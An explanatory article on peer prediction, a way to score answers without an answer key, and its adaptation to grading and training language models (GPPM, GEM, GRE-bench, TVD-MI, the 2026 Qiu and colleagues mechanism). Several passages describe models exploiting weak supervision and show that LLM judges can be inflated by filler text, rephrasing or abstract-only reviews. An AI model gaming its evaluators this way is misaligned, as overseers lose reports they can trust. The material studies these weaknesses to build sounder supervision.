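# Peer prediction as a way to evaluate and train AI systems without correct answers

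## What problem does peer prediction address, and how does it work?

Peer prediction is a family of methods for scoring answers when no correct answer is available for comparison. Several participants, who may be people or AI models, answer the same question without seeing each other's answers. The operator scores each participant by how much their answer helps predict another participant's answer. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004; journal version 2005) named the method and proved its basic result in *Eliciting Informative Feedback*. They had product reviews, refereeing and admissions committees in mind. Since 2024, researchers have applied the idea to language models, both to grade what the models write and to produce a reward for training them.

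A score that needs no answer key could, in principle, work where no answer key is available. But the operator computes it only from participants' answers, so its usefulness for supervising AI depends on whether it rewards accurate answers or only answers that agree.

### Where correct answers run out

Some answers are easy to score once the outcome is known. Anyone can compare a stock tip with the later price, or a weather forecast with the weather. Miller and colleagues were interested in cases where this doesn't work. A product's "quality" may have no objective measure. How often a car breaks down is objective, but only its owners know. An admissions committee member with an effective veto can always make the outcome match her rating by rating the candidate badly. And some outcomes arrive too late for scores based on them to motivate anyone today.

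Advanced AI also raises a different kind of question, one with a ground truth (a correct answer that holds whatever the answerers say) that hardly anyone can establish. In October 2026, for example, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model, on 372 problems, and withdrew three the next day. A sign error had invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

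About 42% of OpenAI's main results came with a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of an argument. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that the mathematician Andrew Sutherland expected most of the results to be correct or fixable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones, and that he worried chiefly about the results without a Lean proof. According to OpenAI, an average result took the equivalent of about three hours of computation by ChatGPT Pro. Human checking is slower. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, went through thirty manuscripts in his specialty and found seven of them relevant and one formally verified.

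Even a machine-checked proof may need a human to check it. In September OpenAI announced a solution to a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, with Lean code attached. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge then showed that the code did not correspond to the written proof, although Hansen thought that it did reflect a solution. Each of these proofs is either valid or not, but few people can tell which.

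In response to the same shortage, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) adapt peer prediction to language models in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. They argue that good supervision is often missing on difficult tasks and that models learn to exploit the weak supervision that remains.

Paying someone to judge the answers works only if the judge is honest and diligent too. In *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024) ask how one would motivate these judges. Miller and colleagues made the same complaint twenty years earlier about the news site Slashdot, where some users rated other users' ratings. The users who rate the ratings also have to be motivated, and their effort could have gone into more reviews.

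### Why paying for agreement fails

When there is no answer key, the obvious approach of paying participants for giving the same answer as their peers has a problem, as a small example shows.

Suppose a product is good with probability 0.8. A reviewer who tries it has a good experience with probability 0.9 if the product is good and 0.3 if it is bad. Everyone knows these numbers. Two reviewers try the product, and their experiences are independent given its quality. Before either reviewer tries it, the chance that each will have a good experience is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78.

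Now one reviewer has a bad experience. The probability that the product is good and she has a bad experience is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08, and the probability that it is bad and she has a bad experience is 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14. So she now thinks the product is good with probability 0.08 / 0.22, or about 0.36. The chance that her peer had a *good* experience is therefore 0.36 × 0.9 + 0.64 × 0.3, or about 0.52. She is less confident in the product, but she still thinks her peer is slightly more likely to have had a good experience than a bad one.

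If the operator pays one dollar for a match, she expects 48 cents for telling the truth and 52 cents for lying, assuming her peer is honest. If she suspects disappointed peers will also lie, she has even more reason to lie. Miller and colleagues compare the effect to herding. In their example, a buyer has a bad experience with an eBay seller who has a spotless history. She still expects the next buyer to have a good experience, so paying her for agreement gives her a reason to keep quiet.

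### The logarithmic scoring rule

The fix comes from the theory of probability forecasts. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability p(y) to each possible outcome y. Under the *logarithmic scoring rule*, her score is log p(y), where y is the outcome that occurred. This example uses natural logarithms throughout, so she scores 0 if she gave that outcome a probability of 1, and −0.69 if she gave it a probability of one half. The penalty grows without limit as the probability she gave it approaches zero.

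The rule is useful because a forecaster gets her highest expected score by stating her real beliefs. If she believes q but states p, her expected score is the sum over outcomes y of q(y) log p(y). Compared with stating q, she loses, on average, the sum of q(y) log [q(y) / p(y)]. This loss is never negative, because log x is at most x − 1, and it is zero only if p and q are the same. A payment with this property is called a *proper scoring rule*.

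Miller and colleagues' theorem holds for any strictly proper scoring rule. They compared the logarithmic rule with two common alternatives, the quadratic and the spherical, for reviewers whose impressions follow a normal distribution. For the same level of effort, the logarithmic payments varied least, which helps if the operator also wants to use scores to identify good reviewers. The drawback of the logarithmic rule is that its penalty has no limit.

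### The method of Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser

A proper scoring rule requires an outcome, and here there is none, so Miller and colleagues use another reviewer's report instead. The reviewer being scored reports only "good" or "bad". The operator works out what someone with that experience should expect a randomly chosen peer to report, then scores that forecast against the peer's actual report.

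In the example, the operator converts a report of "bad" into a forecast that the peer will say "good" with probability 0.52, and a report of "good" into a forecast of 0.85. A reviewer who has had a bad experience and expects her peer to be honest believes the probability is 0.52. If she reports "good", the operator enters 0.85 on her behalf, and a proper scoring rule lowers her expected score because that forecast differs from her belief.

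The proof needs one more condition, which Miller and colleagues call *stochastic relevance*: different experiences must lead to different forecasts about the peer. Without it, the operator's payment would not depend on which report a reviewer gave. They show that if products of different types produce different patterns of experience, the condition fails only by numerical coincidence. When the condition holds, honest reporting is a strict Nash equilibrium, meaning that if the others are honest, each reviewer does strictly worse by lying. Schemes with this property are called *incentive compatible*.

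Much of the later work on AI uses a variant of the payment. When a participant reports a and her peer reports b, the operator pays log P(b given a) − log P(b), the *pointwise mutual information* of the two reports. The added term, − log P(b), removes credit for whatever anyone could have predicted about the peer's report without reading the participant's. It does not depend on what the participant says, so it does not change her incentives. In the example, two reports of "good" earn 0.09 and two reports of "bad" earn 0.78, because "good" is the expected answer. A mismatch costs the participant 0.41, whichever of the two reports is hers.

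Expected payments for the reviewer who has had a bad experience, with an honest peer, come out as follows.

| Payment | Truth ("bad") | Lie ("good") |
|---|---|---|
| One dollar for a match | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Logarithmic rule | −0.69 | −1.01 |
| Pointwise mutual information | 0.17 | −0.15 |

A reviewer whose experience was good also has no reason to lie, because the pointwise payment is about 0.02 if she tells the truth and −0.23 if she lies.

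The theorem shows that the method rewards reviewers for reporting their evidence honestly, but not that the evidence is accurate. Suppose the product is good and our reviewer was unlucky. Her honest report of "bad" is wrong, but her expected payment is still higher if she gives it, because neither she nor the operator can see the product's real quality.

### What the common prior does

All of this relies on a *common prior*, which means that the operator and the reviewers start from the same probabilities for the product's quality and for the experiences it produces. The operator can enter the right forecast on a reviewer's behalf only if he knows what she would believe.

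A modest difference between the operator's prior and the reviewer's can remove the incentive to be honest. Suppose the operator uses 0.8 as before, but the reviewer trusts the manufacturer and privately started at 0.95. After a bad experience, she still thinks the product is good with probability 0.73, and she puts the chance that her peer had a good experience at 0.74. The operator will score her on a forecast of 0.52 if she reports "bad" and 0.85 if she reports "good". Under the logarithmic rule, she expects a score of −0.68 for the truth and −0.62 for the lie, so she lies. The scoring rule is still proper, but the forecast the operator assigns to her honest report doesn't match her beliefs.

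Lu and colleagues describe the need to know the prior as a major obstacle to using the method in practice. A website with years of ratings for similar products might estimate the probabilities from its records, but a panel answering a new research question has no such records to use.

With a common prior in place, the operator can still add a constant to every payment so that nobody owes money, and multiply every payment by the same positive number, without removing the incentive to be honest. The multiplier matters because forming an opinion takes work. A reviewer who never tries the product does best to say "good", and under the logarithmic rule she expects about −0.55 points. One who tries it and reports honestly expects −0.48. If she values the effort of trying the product at a dollar, the operator has to pay a little over 14 dollars per point to make trying it worthwhile. Miller and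 colleagues prove that a suitable multiplier always exists, as long as the other reviewers do their own work and report honestly.

### Mutual information and garbled reports

When two reviewers are honest, the expected pointwise payment equals the *mutual information* between their reports, which measures how much knowing one report reduces uncertainty about the other. It is the sum of P(a, b) log [P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b))] over all pairs of reports (a, b), and it is zero when the reports are independent and positive otherwise. In the example it is only about 0.05 because most products are good and most reviews are favorable, so one review usually reduces uncertainty about the next one only slightly.

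Mutual information gives another way to see why peer prediction rewards honesty. Suppose a reviewer garbles her experience before reporting it, by hiding some of it, adding noise, or changing her answer according to some rule. The *data processing inequality* states that the garbled report cannot carry more information about the peer's report than the original experience did. Anyone who knows her experience learns nothing more about the peer's report from the garbled version, so the experience and the garbled report together carry exactly as much information as the experience alone. The garbled report alone cannot carry more than the two together.

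For instance, a reviewer who reports "good" for half of her bad experiences cuts the mutual information from 0.050 to about 0.021. If the operator pays by mutual information, calculated from the reports participants actually make, she loses more than half of her reward.

The inequality applies only if, apart from the reviewer's own experience, nothing her report depends on helps predict the peer's report. If both reviewers can see an irrelevant feature, such as the colour of the box, and base their reports on it, the inequality does not rule out a higher score. It also allows ties. If a reviewer always swaps "good" and "bad", her reports carry as much information as honest ones, and the operator needs outside knowledge to read them correctly.

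### Uninformative equilibria

Miller and colleagues prove that honesty is *an* equilibrium. They do not claim that it is the only one, and it is not.

Under the pointwise payments in the example, with the operator's probabilities fixed in advance, if every reviewer says "bad" about every product, each earns 0.78 every time. Honest reviewers average only 0.05. A lone reviewer who switches to "good" gets −0.41, so nobody switches. This is an *uninformative equilibrium*, a stable state in which the reports carry no information about the question. The plain logarithmic rule has the same problem with the opposite answer. If everyone always says "good", each reviewer gets −0.16, while honest reviewers average −0.48.

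So a participant who cares only about her score has to guess which equilibrium the others are playing, and the honest one may give the lowest scores. People who grade one another's work face a similar temptation. Lu and colleagues cite a 2016 analysis of peer grading by Gao and others, who found an equilibrium in which every grader takes a low-effort shortcut and no alternative would make some graders better off without making others worse off.

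The operator can remove the reward for always giving the same answer by computing his probabilities from the reports participants actually make, but the equilibrium remains. If everyone always says "bad", then "bad" has probability 1 whether or not he has read anyone's report, so the two logarithms cancel and everyone earns zero. If one reviewer switches to honest reporting while the others don't, she still gains nothing, because her peer's answer is equally predictable whatever she reports, but uninformative reporting no longer earns more than honest reporting.

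### Doing without a known prior

Two well-established methods work without the operator knowing the prior. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, asks each respondent for her own answer and a prediction of how the others will answer. An answer scores highly if it is more common than the respondents collectively predicted, even if it is not the most common answer. In the product example, our disappointed reviewer expects 48% of reviewers to say "bad". She also knows that reviewers who had a good experience will predict only about 15%, so she expects the average prediction to be about 31%. She therefore expects "bad" to be more common than predicted and "good" to be less common. She should say "bad" even though she believes she is in the minority. This calculation still assumes that the reviewers share a prior. Lu and colleagues mention a later use of the same idea,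 to combine answers instead of paying for them. Most people wrongly say that Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania because it is a big, famous city, but "no" is more popular than people predict, so the method picks "no".

The other way is to ask about many similar items and use the reports to estimate how answers to the same item are related. Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013) is the earliest paper that Lu and colleagues cite for this approach. A simple version of the payment gives a reviewer one point for matching her peer on the same product, then subtracts the rate at which their reports on different products match. After a bad experience, she expects 0.48 − 0.22 = 0.26 for telling the truth and 0.52 − 0.78 = −0.26 for lying. Two reviewers who say "good" about everything always match, whether on the same product or different ones, so they earn zero. Later designs refine the payment, including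 one that uses the determinant of a table of joint answers. The operator needs enough items, and they must be similar enough for the comparison to be fair.

Both approaches work best when there are few possible answers, such as the options of a multiple-choice question or a rating from 0 to 10. When the answers are written reviews, two reviewers will hardly ever write the same paragraph, and nobody can usefully predict what share of her peers will write a particular one.

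## How can one written answer be scored by how well it predicts another?

A language model can get around the difficulty with written answers because it assigns a probability to any text, including a paragraph nobody has written before. Lu and colleagues used these probabilities to apply peer prediction to free text. They note that written reviews may be easier to handle than ratings, even though they are far more complex. A language model has already learned a great deal about which statements go together, so it can stand in for the prior that the operator of a review site would otherwise have to know.

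### Turning text into a probability

A language model processes text as a sequence of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it outputs a probability for every possible next token. The model writes by picking one of these tokens and repeating the process. An operator can also score an existing text by feeding in its tokens in order and recording the probability the model gave to each. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text, and the sum of their logarithms is its log probability.

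Suppose two people review the same research paper. The *source* is the reviewer being scored, and the *target* is the reviewer whose text the operator tries to predict. The operator uses a language model, called the *scoring model*, to compute the log probability of the target's review under two prompts. The first prompt contains the source's review and asks for a second review of the same paper. The second prompt is the same except that "Not Available" replaces the source's review. The first log probability minus the second is the pointwise mutual information of the two reviews.

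In an example with invented numbers, the source complains that the paper doesn't compare its method with earlier ones, and the target's review contains the words "criticizes missing baselines".

| Target's next word | Probability without the source's review | Probability with it | Gain in log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| criticizes | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0 |
| missing | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
| baselines | 0.10 | 0.40 | 1.39 |
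| All three | 0.0015 | 0.012 | 2.08 |

The source scores nothing for "criticizes", which was equally likely with or without her review. Most of her score comes from "baselines", which her review made much easier to predict.

This requires access to token probabilities, which companies often withhold for their commercial models. Lu and colleagues therefore used Llama 2, a model anyone can download. They also tried a version without token probabilities, in which GPT-4 breaks the target's review into separate statements and rates each from −3 to 3 according to how strongly the source's review contradicts or supports it. The operator adds up the ratings and treats the total as a gain in log probability. This rough substitute separated good conference reviews from damaged ones less clearly than token probabilities did.

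### GPPM and GSPPM

Lu and colleagues propose two mechanisms. Under the *Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism* (GPPM), the source's score is log P(target's review given source's review), which requires only the first of the two runs. The *Generative Synopsis Peer Prediction Mechanism* (GSPPM) adds a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, to the prompt. A source who only paraphrases the abstract should gain almost nothing, because the scoring model already has the abstract.

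Their theorem is about reviewers who choose how hard to work. High effort gives the source detailed evidence X, low effort gives her only part of it, L, and no effort gives her nothing. Let Y be the review written by a target who works hard and reports honestly. The main assumption is that the scoring model's probabilities for Y are nearly right. For any evidence the source might report, using the model's forecast instead of the true probabilities must lower the average logarithmic score by at most ε. This average loss is called the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*.

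A source who works hard and reports honestly then expects a score of at least −H(Y given X) − ε, where H(Y given X) is the average uncertainty about Y that remains for someone who knows X. A source who knows only L expects at most −H(Y given L), whatever she writes, because under a proper scoring rule no forecast has a higher expected score than the correct one. Hard work therefore raises the expected score by at least I(X; Y given L) − ε over low effort, where I(X; Y given L) is the mutual information, or how much X adds to what L reveals about Y. Once a source has worked hard, the proof guarantees only that she gains less than ε by lying.

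The error can grow when the operator turns scores into money. If high effort costs ten dollars more than low effort and adds half a point of information, the operator has to pay at least 20 dollars per point to cover the difference. At that rate, lying could gain up to 20ε dollars under the guarantee. For GSPPM, Lu and colleagues add that if skimming a paper reveals only what is in its synopsis, the guaranteed extra reward for reading carefully rather than skimming stays the same, while skimming earns little more than doing nothing.

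They tested GPPM on reviews of 300 papers submitted to ICLR 2020, a machine learning conference that publishes its reviews, and on Yelp reviews of 1,000 restaurants. They chose the 2020 conference because few people used AI to write reviews then. In each trial they scored one human review against another, then damaged the first and scored it again. For the conference papers, replacing the first review with a review of a different paper lowered the score by 20.8 points on average, and deleting every other sentence lowered it by 5.1.

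Individual scores were much less reliable than these averages. The change after deleting sentences had a standard deviation of 15.3 points, and Lu and colleagues report that the changes were roughly normally distributed. That implies that more than a third of the damaged reviews scored *higher* than the originals. On Yelp, the average loss was 0.5 points with a standard deviation of 7.3, so picking the intact review by its score would succeed only slightly more often than chance. The scores may be reliable enough for paying someone based on hundreds of reviews, but not for judging a single review.

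Lu and colleagues also replaced human conference reviews with reviews by GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. GPPM scores fell by 2.9 points for GPT-4 and 10.0 for GPT-3.5. GSPPM scores, for which the scoring model is given the abstract, fell by 5.4 and 9.2. The two scales aren't directly comparable, but the drop for GPT-4 divided by its standard deviation was 0.14 with GPPM and 0.36 with GSPPM. Lu and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the scores can distinguish three levels of quality. But they assumed that the human reviews were the best and the GPT-3.5 reviews the worst, and didn't have anyone grade them.

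The result also depended on having GPT-4 rewrite each review as a plain list of judgments before scoring. Without this step, GPPM scores did not distinguish GPT-4's reviews from human ones. GPT-4's scored half a point higher on average, a difference well within chance. Lu and colleagues suspect that this is because most reviews begin by summarizing the paper, which GPT-4 does well. GSPPM did separate human reviews from machine ones on the raw text, but it penalized GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 almost equally, perhaps because their writing styles are similar.

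### GEM: from paying reviewers to evaluating models

Several of the same researchers then adapted the method to compare language models. *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard* (Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues, 2024) introduces the *Generative Estimator for Mutual Information*, or GEM, which uses both runs of the scoring model. The second run doesn't affect a reviewer's incentives, but it matters for evaluation because a long or unusual target review is improbable whatever the source wrote. The difference between the runs, averaged over many papers, estimates the mutual information between the source's reviews and the targets'.

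GEM rewrites both reviews too. GPT-4o lists each opinion on its own line, beginning with "The reviewer appreciates", "criticizes", "questions" or "suggests". Its instructions are to leave out details of the paper's content, including its methods, findings and mathematical symbols. This removes writing style, but also much of what would make a review right or wrong. If one reviewer finds a real error in a proof and another imagines an error in the same proof, GPT-4o could write for both that the reviewer criticizes the proof.

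A variant called GEM-S includes a synopsis in both runs, so it measures only what the source's review adds to the synopsis. If the synopsis is the paper's abstract, for example, a review gets no credit for showing that the paper is about image recognition.

Xu and colleagues compare two sources of reviews, H and L, where L's reviews could be produced by randomly garbling H's without looking at the paper again. H is then at least as informative as L in a sense due to the statistician David Blackwell. They prove (Proposition 3.1) that, with enough papers, H's GEM score is at least L's minus ε if the scoring model's forecasts from H's reviews come within ε of the true probabilities. The proof follows the one for GPPM. Errors in the scoring model's forecasts lower H's score by at most ε, L can't score higher than her information allows because the scoring rule is proper, and H has at least as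 much information as L by the data processing inequality.

The proof requires the loss to be averaged over what targets actually write, as in Lu and colleagues' assumption, but the printed proposition reverses the two distributions in the divergence. Suppose 1% of targets make a certain complaint and the scoring model gives it a probability of zero. The printed divergence is about 0.01, while the one used in the proof is infinite, because a single such complaint gives a score of minus infinity.

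Even with accurate probabilities, the proposition doesn't rank most pairs of reviewers. If one notices flaws in the statistics and the other notices flaws in the writing, neither's review is a garbled version of the other's. Which one scores higher then depends on what the targets tend to mention.

### How GEM compares with an LLM judge

The main alternative is an *LLM judge*, a language model that reads an answer and grades it directly. Xu and colleagues compared GEM, using Llama 3.1 8B as its scoring model, with GPT-4o as an LLM judge. The first test used about 180 student reviews of 30 project proposals from a graduate course. An instructor had graded each review A, B or C. Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones, measured how closely each method's ranking matched the instructor's.

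The judge reached 0.537, GEM-S 0.479 and GEM 0.431. GEM without rewriting reached 0.300, and BLEU, an older measure based on overlapping words, reached 0.023. With this few reviews, the gap between GEM-S and the judge could easily be due to chance. The grades also come from one instructor in one course.

The second test used 300 papers from ICLR 2023. Xu and colleagues changed a human review of each paper and measured how far the average score moved, in standard deviations. The first three changes in the table remove information and should lower the score, while the last three add no information and should not raise it.

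| Change to the review | GPT-4o judge | GEM | GEM-S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −1.290 | −0.401 | −0.409 |
| Delete sentences, then fill the gaps with uninformative ones | −0.417 | −0.308 | −0.206 |
| Replace with an AI review based only on the abstract | +0.715 | −0.191 | −0.566 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | +0.187 | −0.058 | −0.046 |
| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | +0.104 | −0.107 | −0.114 |
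| Add filler text | +0.105 | −0.063 | −0.070 |

The judge was much better at detecting deleted sentences. But it gave higher scores to reviews by Claude 3 Sonnet, which had seen only the abstract, than to reviews by people who presumably had the whole paper. It did so even though it had the full paper and its instructions asked whether the review showed an understanding of the paper and gave specific evidence. GEM-S penalized this substitution more than any other change. The judge's higher scores after rephrasing are weaker evidence against it, since the rephrasing instructions asked for better writing, but filler text should not have raised scores.

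GEM's resistance to manipulation depends on which model does the rewriting. When Xu and colleagues replaced GPT-4o with Llama 3.2 90B as the rewriter, GEM's correlation with the instructor's grades fell to 0.274. With this change, rephrasing with Llama 3.1 raised GEM scores by 0.124 standard deviations, and adding filler raised them by 0.138. Such gains are possible because GEM only estimates mutual information, and the data processing inequality rules them out only for the true value.

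Training the scoring model on more reviews didn't help either. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on reviews of 1,000 other papers to improve its predictions. The penalty for deleting sentences shrank from 0.401 standard deviations to 0.155, and GEM no longer reliably penalized reviews that were based on the abstract. They don't measure how accurate either version's probabilities are, so it is unclear whether the training made them less accurate or the tests don't track accuracy.

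They checked the probabilities for consistency. In theory, the joint probability of two reviews is the same whether one predicts the second from the first or the first from the second. Over 5,328 pairs, the two calculations had a rank correlation of 0.943. Long reviews have low probabilities in either order, so length alone could produce much of this agreement, which makes it weaker evidence of consistency.

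### GRE-bench

Xu and colleagues used GEM to build GRE-bench, a benchmark that ranks language models by the peer reviews they write. New papers and human reviews appear every year, so the benchmark can use papers that weren't in a model's training data. In the first version, 20 models reviewed 300 papers from ICLR 2023, with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model. The models are from 2023 to early 2025 and long out of date, so the results are useful mainly as a test of the metric.

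Within a family of models, larger and newer ones generally scored higher, but the pattern was weaker across families. On plain GEM, the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 17.3, below the much older GPT-3.5 Turbo at 19.3.

Several of the larger models beat the average human reviewer, both on plain GEM and when the synopsis was the abstract. When Xu and colleagues added to the synopsis a summary of the strengths and weaknesses that the paper's authors had stated, human reviewers scored highest. Claude 3 Opus, the top model, scored 25.8 points on plain GEM, 11.5 with the abstract, and 5.9 with the authors' stated points added.

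Their explanation is that large models are good at finding the contributions and limitations that a paper's authors mention, and repeat them in their reviews. People often leave these out because they take time to write and the authors have already stated them. But enough human reviewers include some of them that repeating them helps predict a human review. The choice of synopsis therefore determines whether the benchmark rewards careful reading or independent criticism, and can change whether humans or models score higher.

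To see whether the scoring model mattered, Xu and colleagues repeated the benchmark with the 8B version of Llama 3.1 instead of the 70B version. The two rankings had a correlation of 0.93, or 0.90 when the synopsis included the authors' points. This is encouraging for supervision, since the 8B model ranked much larger models almost the same way the 70B model did. But the two scoring models come from the same family, so they may share errors. Their scores also differed widely. Claude 3 Opus got 60.9 from the 8B model and 25.8 from the 70B model. Both numbers are supposed to estimate the same mutual information, so at least one is far off.

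GEM also still needs human-written reviews as targets.

### Later mutual-information evaluators

*Let's Measure Information Step-by-Step* (Robertson and Koyejo, 2025) scores responses without using token probabilities. A language model, called the critic, is given two responses and asked whether both come from the same original, such as the same document to summarize. Real pairs do, while shuffled pairs combine responses from different originals. The score is the share of real pairs that the critic labels "same" minus the share of shuffled pairs that it labels "same".

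This estimates a different kind of mutual information, based on *total variation distance* (TVD-MI). It is half the sum of |P(a, b) − P(a) P(b)| over all pairs of responses. In the product example with two reviewers, it is about 0.115. A critic that labels a pair "same product" whenever the two reports match does so for 77% of real pairs and 66% of shuffled ones, and the difference between these rates is the TVD-MI, apart from rounding. This difference is also the average payment honest reviewers get under the simple scheme that subtracts the match rate across different products, so the critic in effect extends that scheme to text.

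Another reason for the change is that ordinary mutual information has no upper limit and is hard to establish from limited data. Robertson and Koyejo consider methods that make no assumptions about how responses are distributed and use only which responses recur together. From N pairs, such a method can reliably certify at most log(2kN²) of ordinary mutual information, where k sets how often the limit may fail. For TVD-MI, the limit is 1 − 1/(2kN²), which is close to its maximum of 1.

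With 300 pairs and k = 20, the limit for ordinary mutual information is about 15, below Claude 3 Opus's 25.8 on GRE-bench, so a score that high depends on trusting the scoring model's probabilities. The theorem doesn't show that a language model will be a good critic, though. TVD-MI also cannot exceed 1, so once a response lets the critic recognize every real pair, more detail cannot raise its score.

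In tests across ten domains, Robertson and Koyejo measured how often a pair of faithful responses scored higher than a pair in which one was problematic. Chance would give 0.5. When they altered the responses to fool the evaluator, TVD-MI stayed between 0.70 and 0.77, while LLM judges fell to between 0.54 and 0.67. They caution that shared information may no longer indicate quality if participants add unhelpful content that overlaps.

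The method also takes a lot of computation. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) points out that the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of models, multiplied by the number of items. For 20 models and 300 papers, that is roughly 120,000 comparisons.

Other work examines whether the model's probabilities are accurate. This is hard to check with free text because each pair of answers usually occurs only once, so researchers can't compare the model's estimate with how often the two answers occur together. *PromptNCE* (2026) instead uses three public datasets for which human responses provide a value of pointwise mutual information, and tests the estimates that language models give from prompts alone against those values.

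The broadest comparison so far, *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026), tested GPPM, GEM, TVD-MI and LLM judges on seven datasets of peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions, four of which had human ratings. The tests altered content as well as style. One reversed a review's verdict while keeping its structure and vocabulary, and another made every claim vague and noncommittal.

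As in the GEM experiments, LLM judges agreed best with human ratings but were easier to manipulate than the mutual-information methods. The method most resistant to manipulation was a new one that compares texts statement by statement, whereas GEM works with tokens and TVD-MI with whole responses. Xu, Lu and colleagues count a method as passing a manipulation test if its average score doesn't rise significantly, so a noisy method can pass because the test is too weak to detect a rise. Several of these researchers also developed GEM and GPPM, so an independent comparison would be valuable.

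GPPM and GEM use the scoring model's probabilities as they are. Qiu and colleagues keep the gain in log probability as the source's reward, but also reward the scoring model for the accuracy of its forecasts.

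## What does the 2026 mechanism for scoring models pay for, and what do its theorems prove?

Qiu and colleagues built their mechanism on an earlier one for three people. In *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question*, Schoenebeck and Yu (2023) imagine three friends, Alice, Bob and Chloe, who have watched a political debate. Bob and Chloe each report who they think won. Alice forecasts Bob's report twice, once before she sees Chloe's and once after. Chloe is the source and Bob is the target in this example, but the operator assigns these roles at random. The operator doesn't need to know anyone's prior, because Alice supplies the forecasts.

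The payments depend on two numbers. "Before" is the logarithm of the probability that Alice assigned to Bob's actual report in her first forecast, and "after" is the logarithm of the probability she assigned to it in her second.

| Role | Schoenebeck and Yu | Qiu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Forecaster (Alice) | before + after | before + after |
| Source (Chloe) | after − 3 × before | after − before |
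| Target (Bob) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 2 × (after − before) | 2 × after |

Alice earns a logarithmic score for each forecast, so she does best to state her real beliefs both times. Chloe can't affect Alice's first forecast, so the number that multiplies "before" doesn't affect Chloe's incentives. Schoenebeck and Yu chose 3 so that the three payments add up to twice the gain from Chloe's report. The total then averages twice the mutual information between Bob's and Chloe's reports, given what Alice already knows.

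The theorems prove that honesty is a strict equilibrium and that it gives the group a higher total score than any other way of reporting, except for relabeling, such as everyone swapping the names of the two candidates. The proof assumes that Chloe's opinion matters to the forecast. For any two opinions she might hold, there must be something Alice could know that would make them lead to different forecasts about Bob.

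Schoenebeck and Yu also suggested replacing Alice with a learning algorithm, provided that it can improve its forecast from a single source's report. They added that it may need the item itself as input, as well as past reports. For example, two critics might agree about dramas and disagree about comedies, and an algorithm that isn't given the genre can't interpret their reports. A language model can read the question, but whether one report is enough to improve its forecast depends on the model and the question.

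### Algorithm 1

Qiu and colleagues put language models in Alice's place and allow any number of participants. In their Algorithm 1, n participants answer a question and m scoring models make the forecasts. For each combination of a source participant, a target participant and a scoring model, the operator computes the log probability that the scoring model assigns to the target's answer, with and without the source's answer. The operator adds the difference between these two log probabilities to the source's score and their sum to the scoring model's score.

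In the earlier example, the source's review raised the probability of "criticizes missing baselines" from 0.0015 to 0.012. The source earns 2.08 points, and the scoring model earns log 0.012 + log 0.0015, or −10.93. Understating the initial probability would favor the source but reduce the scoring model's own reward. The target earns nothing in that round. Participants don't know when they are sources or targets, so they can't save their effort for the rounds when they are the source.

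The experiments do not use the scoring model's reward. Qiu and colleagues use small downloaded models unmodified because, they argue, weak models tend not to deceive. They reserve the reward for a future in which people cannot trust even weak models.

In practice, the scoring model's first prompt describes two students, the source and the target, who answer questions independently. It gives three earlier questions with both students' answers, then a new question with the source's answer, and the model has to predict the target's answer. The second prompt mentions only the target and contains only the target's earlier answers.

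Answers in the experiments were typically 300 to 1,000 words long and consisted mostly of reasoning. Qiu and colleagues point out that a source therefore gets most of its points for making the target's argument easier to predict, and relatively few for making the final answer easier to predict.

### Theorem 1: honesty is an equilibrium

In the theorem, each participant has a private answer. An honest participant reports it, and a deceptive one applies some rule that turns it into a different answer. The theorem assumes that all the participants and scoring models share the joint probability distribution that the private answers come from, but the operator doesn't have to know it.

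Theorem 1 makes two claims. One is that honesty is an equilibrium, and the other is that no equilibrium pays more.

For the first claim, suppose everyone else is honest and a source with private answer x reports y instead. The probability of the target's answer b without the source's answer is the same whether the source reports x or y, so it cancels. On average, the source loses log P(b given x) − log P(b given y) for each target. This average loss is never negative because the logarithmic rule is proper.

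Honest reporting may have no advantage over other reports, because Theorem 1 doesn't include Schoenebeck and Yu's condition that different reports lead to different forecasts. If the private answers were independent of one another, every report would earn zero on average, so any way of reporting, including honestly, would be an equilibrium.

In slides for a talk on the paper, Qiu and colleagues discuss a more realistic version of this problem. A participant has no incentive to report something she knows if it has no bearing on anyone else's answer and she knows that nobody else knows it. They suggest making the group large and diverse, so that she can never be sure she is the only one who knows, but they say they are not satisfied with this solution.

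Like Miller and colleagues' theorem, this one is about honesty and not accuracy, so a participant who is sincerely wrong still counts as honest.

Qiu and colleagues conclude that training models on these scores gives them an incentive to converge on honest and informative answers. The theorem proves something weaker: if the models are already honest, none of them can gain by changing its strategy alone. Only experiments can show whether training would make them honest.

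### Theorem 1: no equilibrium pays more

The second claim matters because of the uninformative equilibria described earlier. The proof considers any other equilibrium, in which each participant changes its private answer according to its own rule. The scoring models are rewarded for accurate forecasts, so in equilibrium their forecasts must account for these rules. For example, if every participant always reports "bad", the scoring models must forecast "bad".

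A source's average payment from each target is then the mutual information between their two reports. By the data processing inequality, neither the source's rule nor the target's can increase it. So no equilibrium pays participants more than honesty does, although relabeling the reports pays the same.

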